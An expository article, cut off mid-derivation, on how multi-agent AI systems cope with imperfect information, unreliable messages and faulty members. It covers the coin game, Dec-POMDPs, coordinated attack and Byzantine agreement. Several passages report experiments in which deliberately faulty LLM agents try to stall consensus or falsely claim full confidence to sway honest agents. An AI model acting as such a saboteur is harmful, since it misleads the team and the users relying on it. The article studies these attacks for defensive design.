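# Robustness of multi-agent AI systems to imperfect information and execution

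## What agents are usually assumed to know, see and do

A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents, AI or human, whose actions jointly determine the outcome. Examples include a team of football-playing robots and the controllers of a power grid. Many recent systems use LLM agents. An LLM agent is a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce text, working in a loop towards a goal. It reads observations and acts, for example by calling a tool such as a web search. After each action, the surrounding software adds the result to the agent's history, and the model uses the updated history to choose its next action. A multi-agent system is robust if it keeps working when its members lack information, misread it or fail to act as they intended.

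Engineers connect LLM agents in a few standard ways. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work without contact and a program merges their outputs. In a centralised team, an agent called the orchestrator splits the task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. In a peer-to-peer team, the agents message one another directly. A hybrid team has both an orchestrator and direct messages between the workers. A single agent keeps everything it has read in one memory, whereas a team has to condense that material into messages and loses some of it. How much this matters depends on the task. Compared with a single agent, the teams did up to 81% better on financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, and up to 70% worse on planning problems in which each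 step constrains the next.

Designs for multi-agent AI systems tend to assume that each agent knows what matters to its choice, sees the true state of things, and does exactly what it intends. Any of these assumptions is hidden if the design needs it to work but nobody has stated or tested it. As Chu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *MASBench*, many benchmarks for LLM agents let every agent see more or less everything, which helps hide the second assumption.

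### A game with two coins

We can use a small game to measure the harm from each failure. Two agents each see their own fair coin but not the other's, and each then answers "red" or "blue". They win if their answers match, except when both coins show heads, in which case the answers must differ. The agents may agree on a plan beforehand but cannot communicate once the coins have landed. Physicists call this the CHSH game, after Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt.

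A fixed plan consists of four answers. Write $a_H$ and $a_T$ for the first agent's answers to heads and tails, and $b_H$ and $b_T$ for the second agent's. To win on all four coin pairs, the plan would have to satisfy

$$a_T=b_T,\qquad a_T=b_H,\qquad a_H=b_T,\qquad a_H\neq b_H.$$

The three equalities make all four answers the same, which contradicts the inequality. Every fixed plan therefore loses on at least one pair, the same step on which the proof in *Nonlinear Bell inequality for macroscopic measurements* (2019) turns. Each pair comes up a quarter of the time, so the agents win at most 75% of rounds, and "always red" gets them there. Dice do not help, even dice that both agents can see. A randomised plan is a mixture of fixed plans, as *Optimal bounds on the classical value of the repeated CHSH game* (2026) notes, and a mixture cannot beat its best ingredient. (Agents who share entangled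 quantum particles can reach about 85%, according to *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies*, so even the 75% ceiling has a premise.)

The agents can win 100% of rounds if the first sends the second a single bit reporting its coin. The first always answers red, and the second answers blue if both coins show heads and red otherwise.

Suppose next that the channel flips the bit 10% of the time. When the second agent's own coin shows tails, it answers red whatever the message, so a flipped bit produces a wrong answer only when that coin shows heads, which happens half the time. The agents therefore lose ½ × 10% = 5% of rounds and win 95%. No other plan does better, because whatever rule the first agent follows, the second needs to know the first coin for exactly one result of its own coin, and in that case it can be right at most 90% of the time.

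If the channel works perfectly but one agent gives the opposite of its chosen answer 10% of the time, the agents win 90% of rounds. For each coin pair, the result depends only on whether the answers match, so reversing one answer always turns a win into a loss. This fault lowers the win rate twice as much as the noisy bit does, because the answer matters in every round and the message in only half of them. If both faults occur independently, the win rate is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86%, since a wrong answer sometimes cancels out a wrong message.

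Not knowing the rules can hurt agents more than flaws in the message or in their answers. Consider a game where the message and answers are perfect, but the exception applies to double heads half the time and to double tails the other half, and the agents aren't told which. They can still win every game with a mixed pair, but with a double pair, whatever they answer is right half the time. Their overall win rate is therefore ½ + ½ × ½ = 75%, the same as without a message.

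Performance also depends on whether the agents know about a fault. If the channel flips every bit and the second agent knows this, the agent inverts each bit it receives and the pair wins 100% of the time. If the agent trusts the channel, it answers wrongly whenever its own coin shows heads, and the pair wins 50% of the time, well below what they would get by ignoring the message.

### Incomplete, imperfect and partial information

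Game theory distinguishes incomplete information from imperfect information, following the convention Harsanyi (1967) set out in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*. A player has incomplete information if it lacks knowledge of the game itself, such as another player's payoffs or type (the private facts that determine what that player wants and knows). For example, two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs have incomplete information. A player has imperfect information if it has not seen some earlier move by another player or by chance, as when a poker player cannot see the other hands.

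Under incomplete information, a firm that doesn't know a rival's costs has to guess them, then guess what the rival believes about its own costs, and so on without end. Harsanyi avoided this regress by adding a chance move at the start of the game, which draws each firm's costs and shows each firm only its own. Not knowing a rival's payoffs then amounts to not having seen an earlier move, so one term can cover both cases. An agent has imperfect information if it must act without knowing some past action or fact that matters to its choice.

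The remedy also assumes that all players know the probabilities in the lottery. The 75% win rate in the coin game with an unknown exception depended on this assumption. Agents who were sure the exception was double heads when it was double tails would lose on both double pairs and win only 50% of the time.

Partial observability, a term from control theory, means that each agent receives only a limited or noisy view of the state of the world. The original coin game shows how the three ideas differ. Information is complete because both agents know exactly how they win, but imperfect because neither sees the other's answer before giving its own. The state is partially observable because each agent sees only one of the two coins. The game's two faults are a perception error, in which an agent misreads what another agent did or what state the world is in, and an execution error, in which an agent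 carries out a different action from the one it intended. The second agent makes a perception error when it trusts a flipped bit.

LLM agents struggle with partial views even when every view is accurate. In one task, Chu and colleagues asked five agents, each with access only to its own calendar, to find a 20-minute slot that suited everyone. When the agents simply talked, the four models tested succeeded in between 1% and 22.5% of cases. Success rose to between 42% and 63.5% when the agents kept a structured record of candidate and rejected slots and followed a fixed sequence of search, proposal and vote. The four models, which included GPT-5-nano, were not the strongest available, so these success rates are probably a poor guide to how better models would do. The improvement is more informative because only the procedure for pooling the calendars changed.

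### Common knowledge

An agent can know every relevant fact and still not know what the others know. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that only she knows. This is mutual knowledge. Once one of them says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Formally, let $K^1(A)$ be the set of situations in which every agent knows $A$, and $K^m(A)$ the set in which every agent knows that $K^{m-1}(A)$ holds. Common knowledge of $A$ is the intersection of $K^m(A)$ for all $m$. A public announcement that everyone hears creates all these levels at once, but messages that may get lost do not.

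*Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) defines complete information, in the strict sense, as common knowledge of all payoffs and all available strategies. This does not include knowledge of which plan to follow.

In the coin game with a reliable message, the agents also win every round if the first always answers blue and the second answers blue except on double heads, when it answers red. But if the first agent follows the red plan and the second follows this blue one, their answers differ on the three pairs where they should match, and match on double heads, where they should differ. They lose every round because they have no plan that both know to be the shared one, even though both know the rules, the message arrives intact and neither makes a mistake.

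### The Dec-POMDP

The standard formal model for cooperating agents with different views is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues defined it in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002). In a Markov decision process the next state depends, with fixed probabilities, only on the current state and on what the agent does. The Dec-POMDP adds further agents and restricts what each can see. For two agents it is a tuple $\langle S, A_1, A_2, P, R, \Omega_1, \Omega_2, O, T, K\rangle$:

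| Part | Meaning | In the coin game without messages |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | the possible states, one of them the start | before the toss; the four coin pairs; won; lost |
| $A_1, A_2$ | the actions open to each agent | wait for the toss, then red or blue |
| $P$ | the probability of each next state, given the state and both actions | each coin pair follows the start with probability ¼; the answers then lead to "won" or "lost" |
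| $R$ | one reward for the whole team | 1 for a win, 0 for a loss |
| $\Omega_1, \Omega_2$ | the observations each agent can receive | heads or tails, then the result |
| $O$ | the probability of each pair of observations | each agent sees its own coin, without error |
| $T$ | the number of steps | 2 |
| $K$ | a threshold for the expected total reward | for example 0.75 |

A local policy specifies one agent's action after every possible sequence of its own observations. A joint policy contains one local policy per agent. The decision problem is whether some joint policy earns at least $K$ on average. In the coin game, the best joint policy earns 0.75 on average.

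$O$ expresses the assumption about what agents see. The assumption holds if every observation reveals the true state, and it fails in the coin game with messages when $O$ gives the wrong bit a probability of 10%. $P$ expresses the assumption about execution. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, use the example of two robots that cannot see each other and have to meet on a grid as soon as possible. Each move succeeds with some probability, and otherwise the robot stays where it was. In the coin game, imperfect execution would mean that an intended "red" leads 10% of the time to the state that "blue" should have produced.

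The assumption about knowledge covers the whole tuple. Whoever computes the joint policy is assumed to have the right states, probabilities and rewards, and every agent is assumed to receive its own part of the same plan. Goldman and Zilberstein make this assumption explicitly, arguing that cooperating agents can usually share information fully while they plan, even if they cannot do so while they act. A designer who has modelled a source of error in $P$ or $O$ can therefore calculate how much it lowers performance and plan around it, but an error in the tuple itself does not show up in the calculation. For example, the 95% figure for the noisy channel is a sound forecast only if the channel flips one bit in ten.

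### How hard it is to find the best plan

Even with a correct tuple, the best joint policy may be infeasible to compute. For one agent that sees the full state, the decision problem is complete for P, the class of problems a computer can solve in time that grows polynomially with the size of the input. ("Complete" means that the problem belongs to the class and is at least as hard as any other problem in it.) For one agent with a partial view, it is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially. Bernstein and colleagues proved that with two or more agents it is complete for NEXP, the class of problems that an imaginary machine that guesses right at every choice could solve in exponential time. Membership in NEXP requires $T$ to be smaller than the number of states, but the hardness result holds without that condition.

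The number of possible policies grows rapidly with the number of answers. If each agent sees one coin and gives one answer, it has 4 possible local policies, so there are 16 pairs to check. If each agent sees a fresh coin before each of two answers and may use everything it has seen so far, it has 64 local policies, and there are 4,096 pairs. With three answers there are about 268 million pairs, and with five about 2 × 10³⁷.

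The proof resembles the coin game. It starts from a known NEXP-complete problem, which is to decide whether given types of tile can cover a huge square grid so that all neighbours fit. The environment picks two positions at random and tells each agent one of them. Each agent names a tile, and the team receives a penalty if the two tiles could not belong to one correct tiling. Since neither agent knows the other's position, they can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if their policies encode the same complete and correct tiling. The input gives the grid's width in binary, so thirty digits are enough for a grid up to a billion squares wide.

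Mathematicians have proved that P and NEXP differ, so no algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time. If EXP (exponential time) and NEXP also differ, as most theorists believe, the worst cases take longer than exponential time. According to *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014), solving them probably takes double exponential time in practice. The result holds even when the agents' combined observations always reveal the state, as the two coins do. The problem is hard because no agent has both pieces of information when it chooses. In a shorter version of the paper, posted online in 2013, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman add that the problem becomes undecidable without a time limit, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case, however long it runs.

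These results concern the worst case and the exact optimum. Particular problems can be easy, as the 16 pairs in the coin game show. Goldman and Zilberstein found classes of Dec-POMDP whose difficulty ranges from NEXP down to P, and gave polynomial-time algorithms for some in which the agents share a goal but neither agent's moves and observations affect the other's. However, they cite a proof that even guaranteed approximation remains in the hard class for general problems, and they show that adding communication does not change the worst-case difficulty of any class they study. Bernstein and colleagues mention a tractable method, but it requires the agents to share their information about the state at every step, which removes most of the decentralisation.

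The theorem has narrower implications for LLM agents than its severity suggests, because their designers do not compute optimal joint policies. They write prompts, choose who may message whom and see whether the result is good enough. The theorem therefore gives no estimate of how often such a team will fail. However, it rules out a fast general method for finding the best plan for any team whose information is divided among its members. Designers therefore have to rely on special structure in the task, or on plans that work without being optimal and whose premises they then have to check.

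## Agreeing over unreliable messages and with faulty members

In the coin game, the two agents could agree on a plan before the coins landed. Agents that must agree on a plan while already working depend on messages, and a sender often cannot tell whether a message arrived. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, proved that this uncertainty alone can make it impossible to guarantee joint action, even when every message happens to arrive.

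### The coordinated attack problem

Two divisions of an army are camped on hilltops above a valley that the enemy holds. If both attack at the same time, they win, but if only one attacks, it loses. The generals have no plan yet and can communicate only through a messenger, who normally crosses in an hour but may get lost or be captured. Neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will too.

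Suppose General A's message "attack at dawn" reaches General B. B now knows the plan, but A does not know that B knows it, so A will not attack. B therefore sends an acknowledgement. When it arrives, A knows that B knows the plan, but B does not know whether A received the acknowledgement, and B knows that A will not attack without it. B now needs an acknowledgement of the acknowledgement. Each delivered message adds one level of knowledge but leaves its sender unsure whether it arrived.

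To prove that no number of messages is enough, call a protocol correct if neither general ever attacks alone and neither attacks when no message has arrived. Suppose some correct protocol can lead to an attack, and take the case where it does so with the fewest delivered messages, $d$.

- $d$ cannot be 0, because without any message neither general attacks.
- If $d$ is at least 1, look at the last message to arrive before the attack, and imagine that this message and all later ones fail. Its sender sees exactly what it saw before, and so still attacks.
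- Since the protocol is correct, the other general attacks as well. The generals have now attacked after only $d-1$ deliveries, which contradicts the choice of $d$.

A correct protocol therefore never leads to an attack. (Halpern and Moses put an exclamation mark after this result.)

They trace the result to common knowledge. Under a correct protocol, whenever the generals attack, it is common knowledge between them that they are attacking. But if any message may fail, messages cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so without them. Acknowledgements can take the generals to any finite level of "A knows that B knows", but the attack requires every level. Dropping the demand that the attacks be simultaneous does not help, because no protocol can guarantee even that if one general attacks, the other eventually will. Guaranteed delivery does not help either if there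 is no limit on how long it takes. In that case, as *A computer scientist looks at game theory* restates the theorem, it can never be common knowledge that a message has arrived.

The theorem allows common knowledge that does not come from messages. If all agents can read the same clock, at five o'clock it is common knowledge that it is five o'clock. Agents can also start out with shared information. Two generals who agreed at headquarters to attack at dawn need no messenger. A designer can give LLM agents shared information in the same way, by writing a rule into every agent's prompt along with the statement that every agent has it. This works only if all of them received the same version.

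Another option is to accept a small risk. Halpern and Moses note that generals can achieve the weaker goal that if one attacks, the other very probably attacks too. For example, A could send three messengers and attack at dawn regardless, while B attacks if at least one arrives. If each messenger independently fails 10% of the time, A attacks alone one time in a thousand. But A has to be willing to attack without being sure that B will, and that depends on how bad a lone attack would be.

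### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, added those costs. Two players each choose A or B. Chance first picks one of two games, game *b* with probability $q<\tfrac12$ and game *a* otherwise. The payoffs satisfy $L>M>0$:

| Choices | Game *a* | Game *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | $M$ each | 0 each |
| Both choose B | 0 each | $M$ each |
| One chooses A, the other B | 0 for A, $-L$ for B | 0 for A, $-L$ for B |

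A is the safe choice, and B brings a gain only if the game is *b* and the other player also chooses B. Only player 1 learns which game it is. In game *a*, the computers send no messages. In game *b*, player 1's computer sends a message to player 2's, and each computer automatically answers every message it receives. Each message has a probability $\varepsilon$ of being lost, and the exchange ends when one is lost. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer has sent and chooses A or B.

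In game *a*, A is never worse than B, so suppose player 1 chooses A there. The induction starts with the case where player 2's computer has sent nothing. Either the game is *a*, or the game is *b* and the first message failed. The odds are $1-q$ to $q\varepsilon$, so game *a* is more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* sets $q$ at 0.49. With that value and a failure rate of 1%, player 2 is 99% sure that the game is *a*. Player 2 would probably lose $L$ by choosing B, and so chooses A.

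Now take a player 1 whose computer has sent exactly one message. This player knows that the game is *b* and has had no reply. Either the message failed, which has probability $\varepsilon$, or it arrived and the reply failed, which has probability $(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon$. The probability that player 1's own message was the one that failed is therefore

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon}=\frac{1}{2-\varepsilon}.$$

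This is more than one half however small $\varepsilon$ is. If the message did fail, player 2's computer has sent nothing and player 2 chooses A. B therefore earns player 1 at most

$$\frac{-L+(1-\varepsilon)M}{2-\varepsilon}<0,$$

while A earns 0 for certain. Player 1 chooses A.

Player 2 faces the same odds when their computer has sent one message. That reply probably failed to arrive, in which case player 1's computer has sent only one message and player 1 chooses A. The same reasoning applies to each higher count in turn, so the players choose A however many messages they have exchanged.

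With a failure rate of 1%, the computers exchange 100 messages on average in game *b*, and the first ten all arrive 90% of the time. Both players then know the game and a good deal about each other's knowledge, yet they earn 0 when they could have earned $M$. Rubinstein argues that players with a large but finite number of levels of mutual knowledge can behave quite differently from players with common knowledge.

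The automatic replies cause the coordination problem. At a failure rate of 1%, a missing reply raises player 1's estimate that the message failed from 1% to just over 50%. Suppose instead that player 1's computer sends its one message and player 2's never replies. Player 1 then believes with probability $1-\varepsilon$ that the message arrived. If player 2 chooses B on receiving it, B earns player 1 an average of $(1-\varepsilon)M-\varepsilon L$, which is positive as long as $\varepsilon<M/(M+L)$. When $L$ is twice $M$, this holds for any failure rate below one third. Player 2, on receiving the message, knows both the game and player 1's choice. At a failure rate of 1%, the players now succeed in 99% of the *b* games.

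*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) reaches a similar result with a mediator who informs both players on equal terms. The players can then coordinate if the failure rate is below a limit that depends on the payoffs. In contrast, *Faulty Communication* (Morris, 2000) finds that Rubinstein's conclusion still holds with more realistic timing and more than two players, and may hold when players decide for themselves whether to communicate. A designer who wants one message and no reply should probably impose that as a rule.

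Rubinstein's players also care only about their own payoffs. A team would instead care about the total payoff, and its plan could be for each player to choose B as soon as that player knows that the game is *b*. A player 1 without a reply still thinks it slightly more likely than not that player 2 will choose A. But A is now risky too, because if the message did arrive, player 2 will be alone in choosing B. B is the better choice whenever $2M(1-\varepsilon)>\varepsilon L$. At a failure rate of 1%, this holds unless the loss from a mismatch, $L$, is at least 198 times $M$. LLM agents that work for the same user look more like this team than like Rubinstein's players, provided that they weigh the team's losses. They still need to know which plan they share, since "always choose A" is also stable.

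### Approximate common belief

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, give a way to measure how close agents are to common knowledge. Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, states the definition for two agents. An agent *p*-believes an event if it gives the event a probability of at least $p$. The event is common *p*-belief if both agents *p*-believe it, both *p*-believe that both *p*-believe it, and so on. With $p=1$, this amounts to common knowledge.

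Monderer and Samet found an equivalent test that doesn't require checking infinitely many levels. An event is *p*-evident if, whenever it happens, both agents *p*-believe that it has happened. An event $E$ is common *p*-belief exactly when some *p*-evident event has happened and both agents *p*-believe $E$ whenever that *p*-evident event happens.

In the version of the mail game without replies, suppose player 1 sends the message and player 2 receives it. Player 2 is then certain that this has happened, and player 1 gives it a probability of $1-\varepsilon$. Both are also certain that the game is *b*. At a failure rate of 1%, one delivered message is therefore enough to make game *b* common 99%-belief. With automatic replies, game *b* is never even common 50%-belief. At each message count, a player thinks it more likely than not that the other is one step behind, so each further level of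 the definition rules out one more count until none remains. Morris gets the same result for common $p$-belief, for every $p$ of one half or more, in an abstract example with the same structure.

The payoffs determine how much belief is enough. B is worth choosing if the other player will choose it with probability above $L/(L+M)$, which is two thirds when $L$ is twice $M$. Common *p*-belief above that level can support joint action, and below it the safe choice is better. Even above that level, the players can't be certain of coordinating, because perfect coordination still requires common knowledge, as Morris and Shin (1996) note in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*.

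Morris uses the term iterated *p*-belief for a chain in which agent 1 believes that agent 2 believes that agent 1 believes the plan, and so on, with high probability each time. This is the wrong condition to test for here, because it does not guarantee common belief. Morris constructs cases in which it holds almost always although the event is never common belief at any level above one half. The two conditions differ because an agent can give each of two facts a probability of 60% and give much less to both being true together.

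### Retries, deadlines and actions that are safe alone

Engineers use a few techniques to cope with unreliable networks, and the mail game helps to explain why they work. Sending a message several times lowers $\varepsilon$. If each copy has an independent 10% chance of failing, sending three copies lowers the failure rate to 0.1%. But copies sent while the recipient's server is down all fail together. Repetition can also cause errors, since an agent that receives "pay this invoice" three times may pay three times. Senders therefore number their instructions so that the recipient can ignore duplicates.

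Agents can use a deadline to decide what to do when no reply comes, for example by cancelling the job at noon. A deadline ends the waiting but cannot guarantee agreement, because the last message before noon may fail. It also requires the agents' clocks to be synchronized.

The most dependable approach is to make an action safe to take alone, which lowers $L$. Suppose one agent copies a database to a new server while another redirects the users there. If the first agent deletes the old copy straight away, a lost message can leave users with no data, whereas if it keeps the old copy until it receives confirmation, a lost message only wastes some disk space. In Rubinstein's game, even with the automatic replies, a player who has received no reply will choose B once $L<(1-\varepsilon)M$, provided the other player chooses B on learning the game, so the induction fails. This approach requires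 the designer to know which actions are harmless alone, and some actions, such as sending an email to a customer, cannot be made harmless.

### Members that may do anything

So far every agent has been honest and only the channel has failed. A Byzantine agent may behave in any way, through fault or malice. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease. Their work established the classical bound that, without digital signatures, a group needs more than $3f$ members to tolerate $f$ Byzantine ones.

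In their version of the problem, a commander sends an order to several lieutenants. All honest lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is honest, it must be the commander's order. Three members cannot guarantee this if one of them may be faulty. Suppose the commander is honest and orders an attack, but lieutenant Y is faulty and tells lieutenant X that the order was to retreat. X must attack, because the commander is honest. Now suppose the commander is faulty and orders X to attack and Y to retreat, and Y honestly reports the order to retreat. X receives the same messages as before, so X attacks. By the same reasoning, Y follows the commander's order to retreat, so the two honest lieutenants act differently.

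Further rounds of messages do not help, because the faulty member can keep sending messages that are consistent with its earlier false ones. A group of $3f$ members cannot tolerate $f$ faults either. If it could, three members could each simulate $f$ of its members and so tolerate one fault, which the argument above rules out.

Four members, a commander and three lieutenants, can tolerate one faulty member. Each lieutenant passes the order it received to the other two and follows the majority of the three versions it then has. If the commander is honest, each honest lieutenant gets the true order from both the commander and the other honest lieutenant, which is a majority. If the commander is faulty, all three lieutenants are honest and have the same three versions, so they reach the same decision.

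The positive result assumes that every message arrives within a known time, every recipient knows who sent it, at most $f$ members are faulty, and honest members carry out the protocol exactly. Signatures remove the bound, because Y can no longer invent an order from the commander, but they add the assumption that nobody has stolen a key. LLM agents make two of these assumptions harder to rely on. Several agents that run on the same model may misread the same sentence in the same way, which could push the number of faulty members above $f$, and a language model does not guarantee that it will carry out a protocol exactly.

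### An agreement game for LLM agents

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tests whether language models can reach agreement by themselves. Each agent in a group starts with a random whole number between 0 and 50. In each round, every agent proposes a number and sends it to all the others with a short public justification. Each agent also sees a summary of the previous round and its own private notes, and votes to stop or continue. The game ends when at least two thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds.

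A run counts as a valid consensus if all honest agents end with the same number and that number was some honest agent's starting number. No agent has any reason to prefer one number to another. Without faulty members, ordinary software could solve this in one round by having every agent adopt the smallest number on the list and vote to stop. The agents were instead told to look at what most agents were proposing and to propose something that would help, which is little guidance when nearly all the starting numbers differ.

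Two models took part, Qwen3-8B and the larger Qwen3-14B, in groups of 4, 8 and 16. With no faulty agents at all, only 41.6% of runs ended in valid consensus:

| Runs without faulty agents | Valid consensus |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt warns of possible faulty agents | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt without the warning | 75.4% |
| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% |
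| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |

Larger groups did worse. Berdoz and colleagues cite concurrent work by Grötschla and others, which also found that LLM agents coordinate less well as the network grows.

Even with no Byzantine agents present, Qwen3-14B succeeded 16 percentage points more often and took half as long when the prompt did not warn about them. The paper describes this as the effect of mentioning Byzantine agents, but its appendix shows that one prompt warns that the network may contain agents trying to prevent agreement, while the other assures the agents that everyone is honest and adds "trust them!" The experiment therefore compares a warning with a reassurance, and a prompt that left the subject out might produce results between the two or outside their range.

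The warning prompt also contradicts itself. One rule requires all agents to propose the same value, but the winning condition requires this only of the honest ones. An agent that follows the rule has no reason to stop while even one saboteur holds out. A later voting prompt does tell the agents that faulty members may never agree and that this is acceptable. The number of stalls caused by the contradiction is hard to determine.

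Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to a group of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. These attackers were weaker than those in the classical theory. They could propose any number and give any reason, but they could not impersonate others or block messages, and they had to send everyone the same message, so they could not issue conflicting orders as the faulty commander could. Even so, a single Byzantine agent made the success rate collapse.

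In nearly all the failures, the groups ran out of rounds before agreeing. They rarely settled on an invalid number. Computer scientists call failing to reach a decision a loss of liveness, and reaching a wrong one a loss of safety. A loss of liveness is easier to handle, because a supervising program can detect the timeout and switch to a fallback.

The attackers had to cause these stalls by influencing the honest agents' proposals and votes, because the attackers' votes alone could not stop the game from ending. With one faulty agent, six of nine votes end the game, so it can end even if two of the eight honest agents vote to continue. With three or four faulty agents, the eight honest votes are just enough to end the game, so the attackers can keep it going if even one honest agent votes to continue.

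The rarity of wrong numbers is weaker evidence than it seems, because the attackers' main instructions were to prevent agreement. Under those instructions, they lost if all the honest agents ended with the same number, even one an attacker had chosen. Attackers trying to plant a particular number might succeed more often, and Berdoz and colleagues list the use of a single attack strategy as a limitation.

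There are other reasons to treat the figures with caution. Each configuration ran only 25 times, so a measured rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 32% to 68%. The paper also reports 600 runs without faulty agents, although twelve configurations at 25 runs each come to 300. The most important reason is that both models are small and belong to one family. The 14B model succeeded more than four times as often as the 8B model, so these failure rates may not be close to those of the strongest models of 2026.

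The results are a better guide to design than to the abilities of current models. When agents need to agree on an arbitrary value, such as which of them takes a task, they can make proposals and let a conventional program pick one by a fixed rule instead of negotiating. Similarly, in the calendar task of Chu and colleagues, a fixed procedure for pooling information raised success sharply.

### Combining answers when some members are faulty

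Many teams need to find the right answer to a question, which differs from agreeing on an arbitrary number because members can judge an answer on its merits. A robust aggregation rule is meant to combine these judgements without letting faulty members distort the result.

Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, divide the work between agents that write answers and agents that score them. Each evaluator scores every answer on five criteria, so its verdict is a point in five-dimensional space. The system combines the verdicts on an answer by taking their geometric median, the point $z$ with the smallest total distance to all of them:

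$$s_i=\arg\min_{z}\sum_{k}\lVert z-A_i^k\rVert,$$

where $A_i^k$ is evaluator $k$'s verdict on answer $i$. The answer with the highest combined score wins. A single wild verdict can drag an average a long way, but as long as most evaluators are honest, the geometric median stays near their verdicts. Jo and Park assume signed messages, a known limit on delays and an honest majority in both groups of agents. They also use a broadcast protocol that stops a faulty agent from telling different evaluators different things. These assumptions let the method tolerate almost half the evaluators being faulty, where the classical bound without signatures stops short of a third.

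In one worked example, eight honest evaluators scored ten answers, and the faulty evaluators gave full marks to a faulty answer and zero to the rest. The system, which used the geometric median, still chose a correct answer with six faulty evaluators and failed with seven, as the theory predicts. Applied to the same scores, a plain average would have chosen the same correct answer with up to five. The geometric median tolerated only one more faulty evaluator, probably because scores are capped at 100, which already limits the damage an attacker can do.

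The honest evaluators also made mistakes, ranking an incorrect answer fourth out of ten with a combined score of 83, while a correct one received 56. No rule for combining scores can correct a mistake that most of the honest evaluators share.

The method correctly answered 71 of 100 questions from a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice problems, compared with 64 and 50 for two voting schemes in which a leader proposes an answer. But Jo and Park did not run those schemes in full, and the comparison depends on their assumption that the leader's answer would rank about a third or halfway down the list. The evidence that the method is faster is somewhat stronger. It took about 221 seconds however many agents were faulty, whereas simulated leader-based schemes slowed down with each faulty leader in their worst case, where faulty leaders come one after another.

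*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-Anchored Consensus, a method that uses no separate evaluators. Each agent answers the question, then scores its own answer and its neighbours' answers. It discards up to $F$ of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own, where $F$ is the number of bad neighbours the designer wants to tolerate. It then revises its own answer using those that remain, and the cycle repeats. The network needs enough links that information can still spread from at least one agent to all the others after every agent has ignored $F$ neighbours.

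The scoring rule corrects a flawed assumption in an earlier method, CP-WBFT, which weights each answer by the confidence its sender reports. This works if faulty agents report their confidence honestly. Lee and colleagues tested faulty agents that always claimed full confidence. In groups of seven with one such attacker and two weaker honest agents, the majority of honest agents was right on 38% to 49% of competition mathematics problems under CP-WBFT and on 78% or 79% under the new method.

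These experiments mostly used older or smaller models, but one used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model of 2026. Four honest agents running on it faced three attackers on a set of hard competition problems. The honest agents' accuracy fell from 100% to 10% under CP-WBFT and to 93% under Self-Anchored Consensus. A strong model therefore does not protect agents whose rule relies on the wrong signal. Self-Anchored Consensus prevented most of the harm, but the honest agents would have done better without discussion, since each had already solved every problem before it began. Separate answers would also have cost less, since they take seven model calls, while six rounds among seven agents take 91. The case for discussion is stronger when some honest agents are weak. In another test, on 500 mathematics problems, the method raised the weaker agents' accuracy from about 43% to between 55% and 60%, while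 the stronger ones improved slightly.

Three attackers among seven members exceeds the classical bound of two. This does not contradict the bound, because the method does not guarantee agreement and because the agents can check an answer against the problem, which they could not do with an order to attack or retreat. Lee and colleagues prove that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. This guarantee helps little if the agent cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, and an overconfident agent may discard its neighbours' correct answers. The attackers in the tests were also fairly crude, repeating a weaker model's stored answers without adapting to the discussion. The test with GPT-5.6 Sol measured correct answers, so it does not show how often strong models would agree on a number when no number is better than another.

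## Repeated cooperation when moves go wrong or are misread

Most of the agents in the last section shared a goal. Agents that work for different people often don't, but if they deal with each other repeatedly, each can reward or punish the other's last move. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard model of this. In every round, two players choose at the same moment to cooperate or defect, and receive these payoffs:

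| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3 each | 0 for player 1, 5 for player 2 |
| Player 1 defects | 5 for player 1, 0 for player 2 | 1 each |

In a single round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Over many rounds, two players who keep cooperating average 3 each per round, while two who keep defecting average 1.

A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then repeats the other player's previous move. The strategy, which *Evolutionary games on graphs* credits to Anatol Rapoport, became famous by winning Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. Two tit-for-tat players who never make a mistake cooperate in every round.

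### One mistake between two tit-for-tat players

If player 1 means to cooperate but defects by accident, player 2 copies the defection in the next round, while player 1 copies player 2's cooperation. They then take turns defecting and average 2.5. Coding agents that undo each other's edits can fall into a similar exchange. A second mistake either restores cooperation or leaves both players defecting until another mistake occurs.

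To find the long-run average, follow player 1's move in round 1, player 2's in round 2, player 1's in round 3, and so on. Each move is a copy of the one before. If each copy comes out wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, the $n$th move in the chain is cooperative with probability

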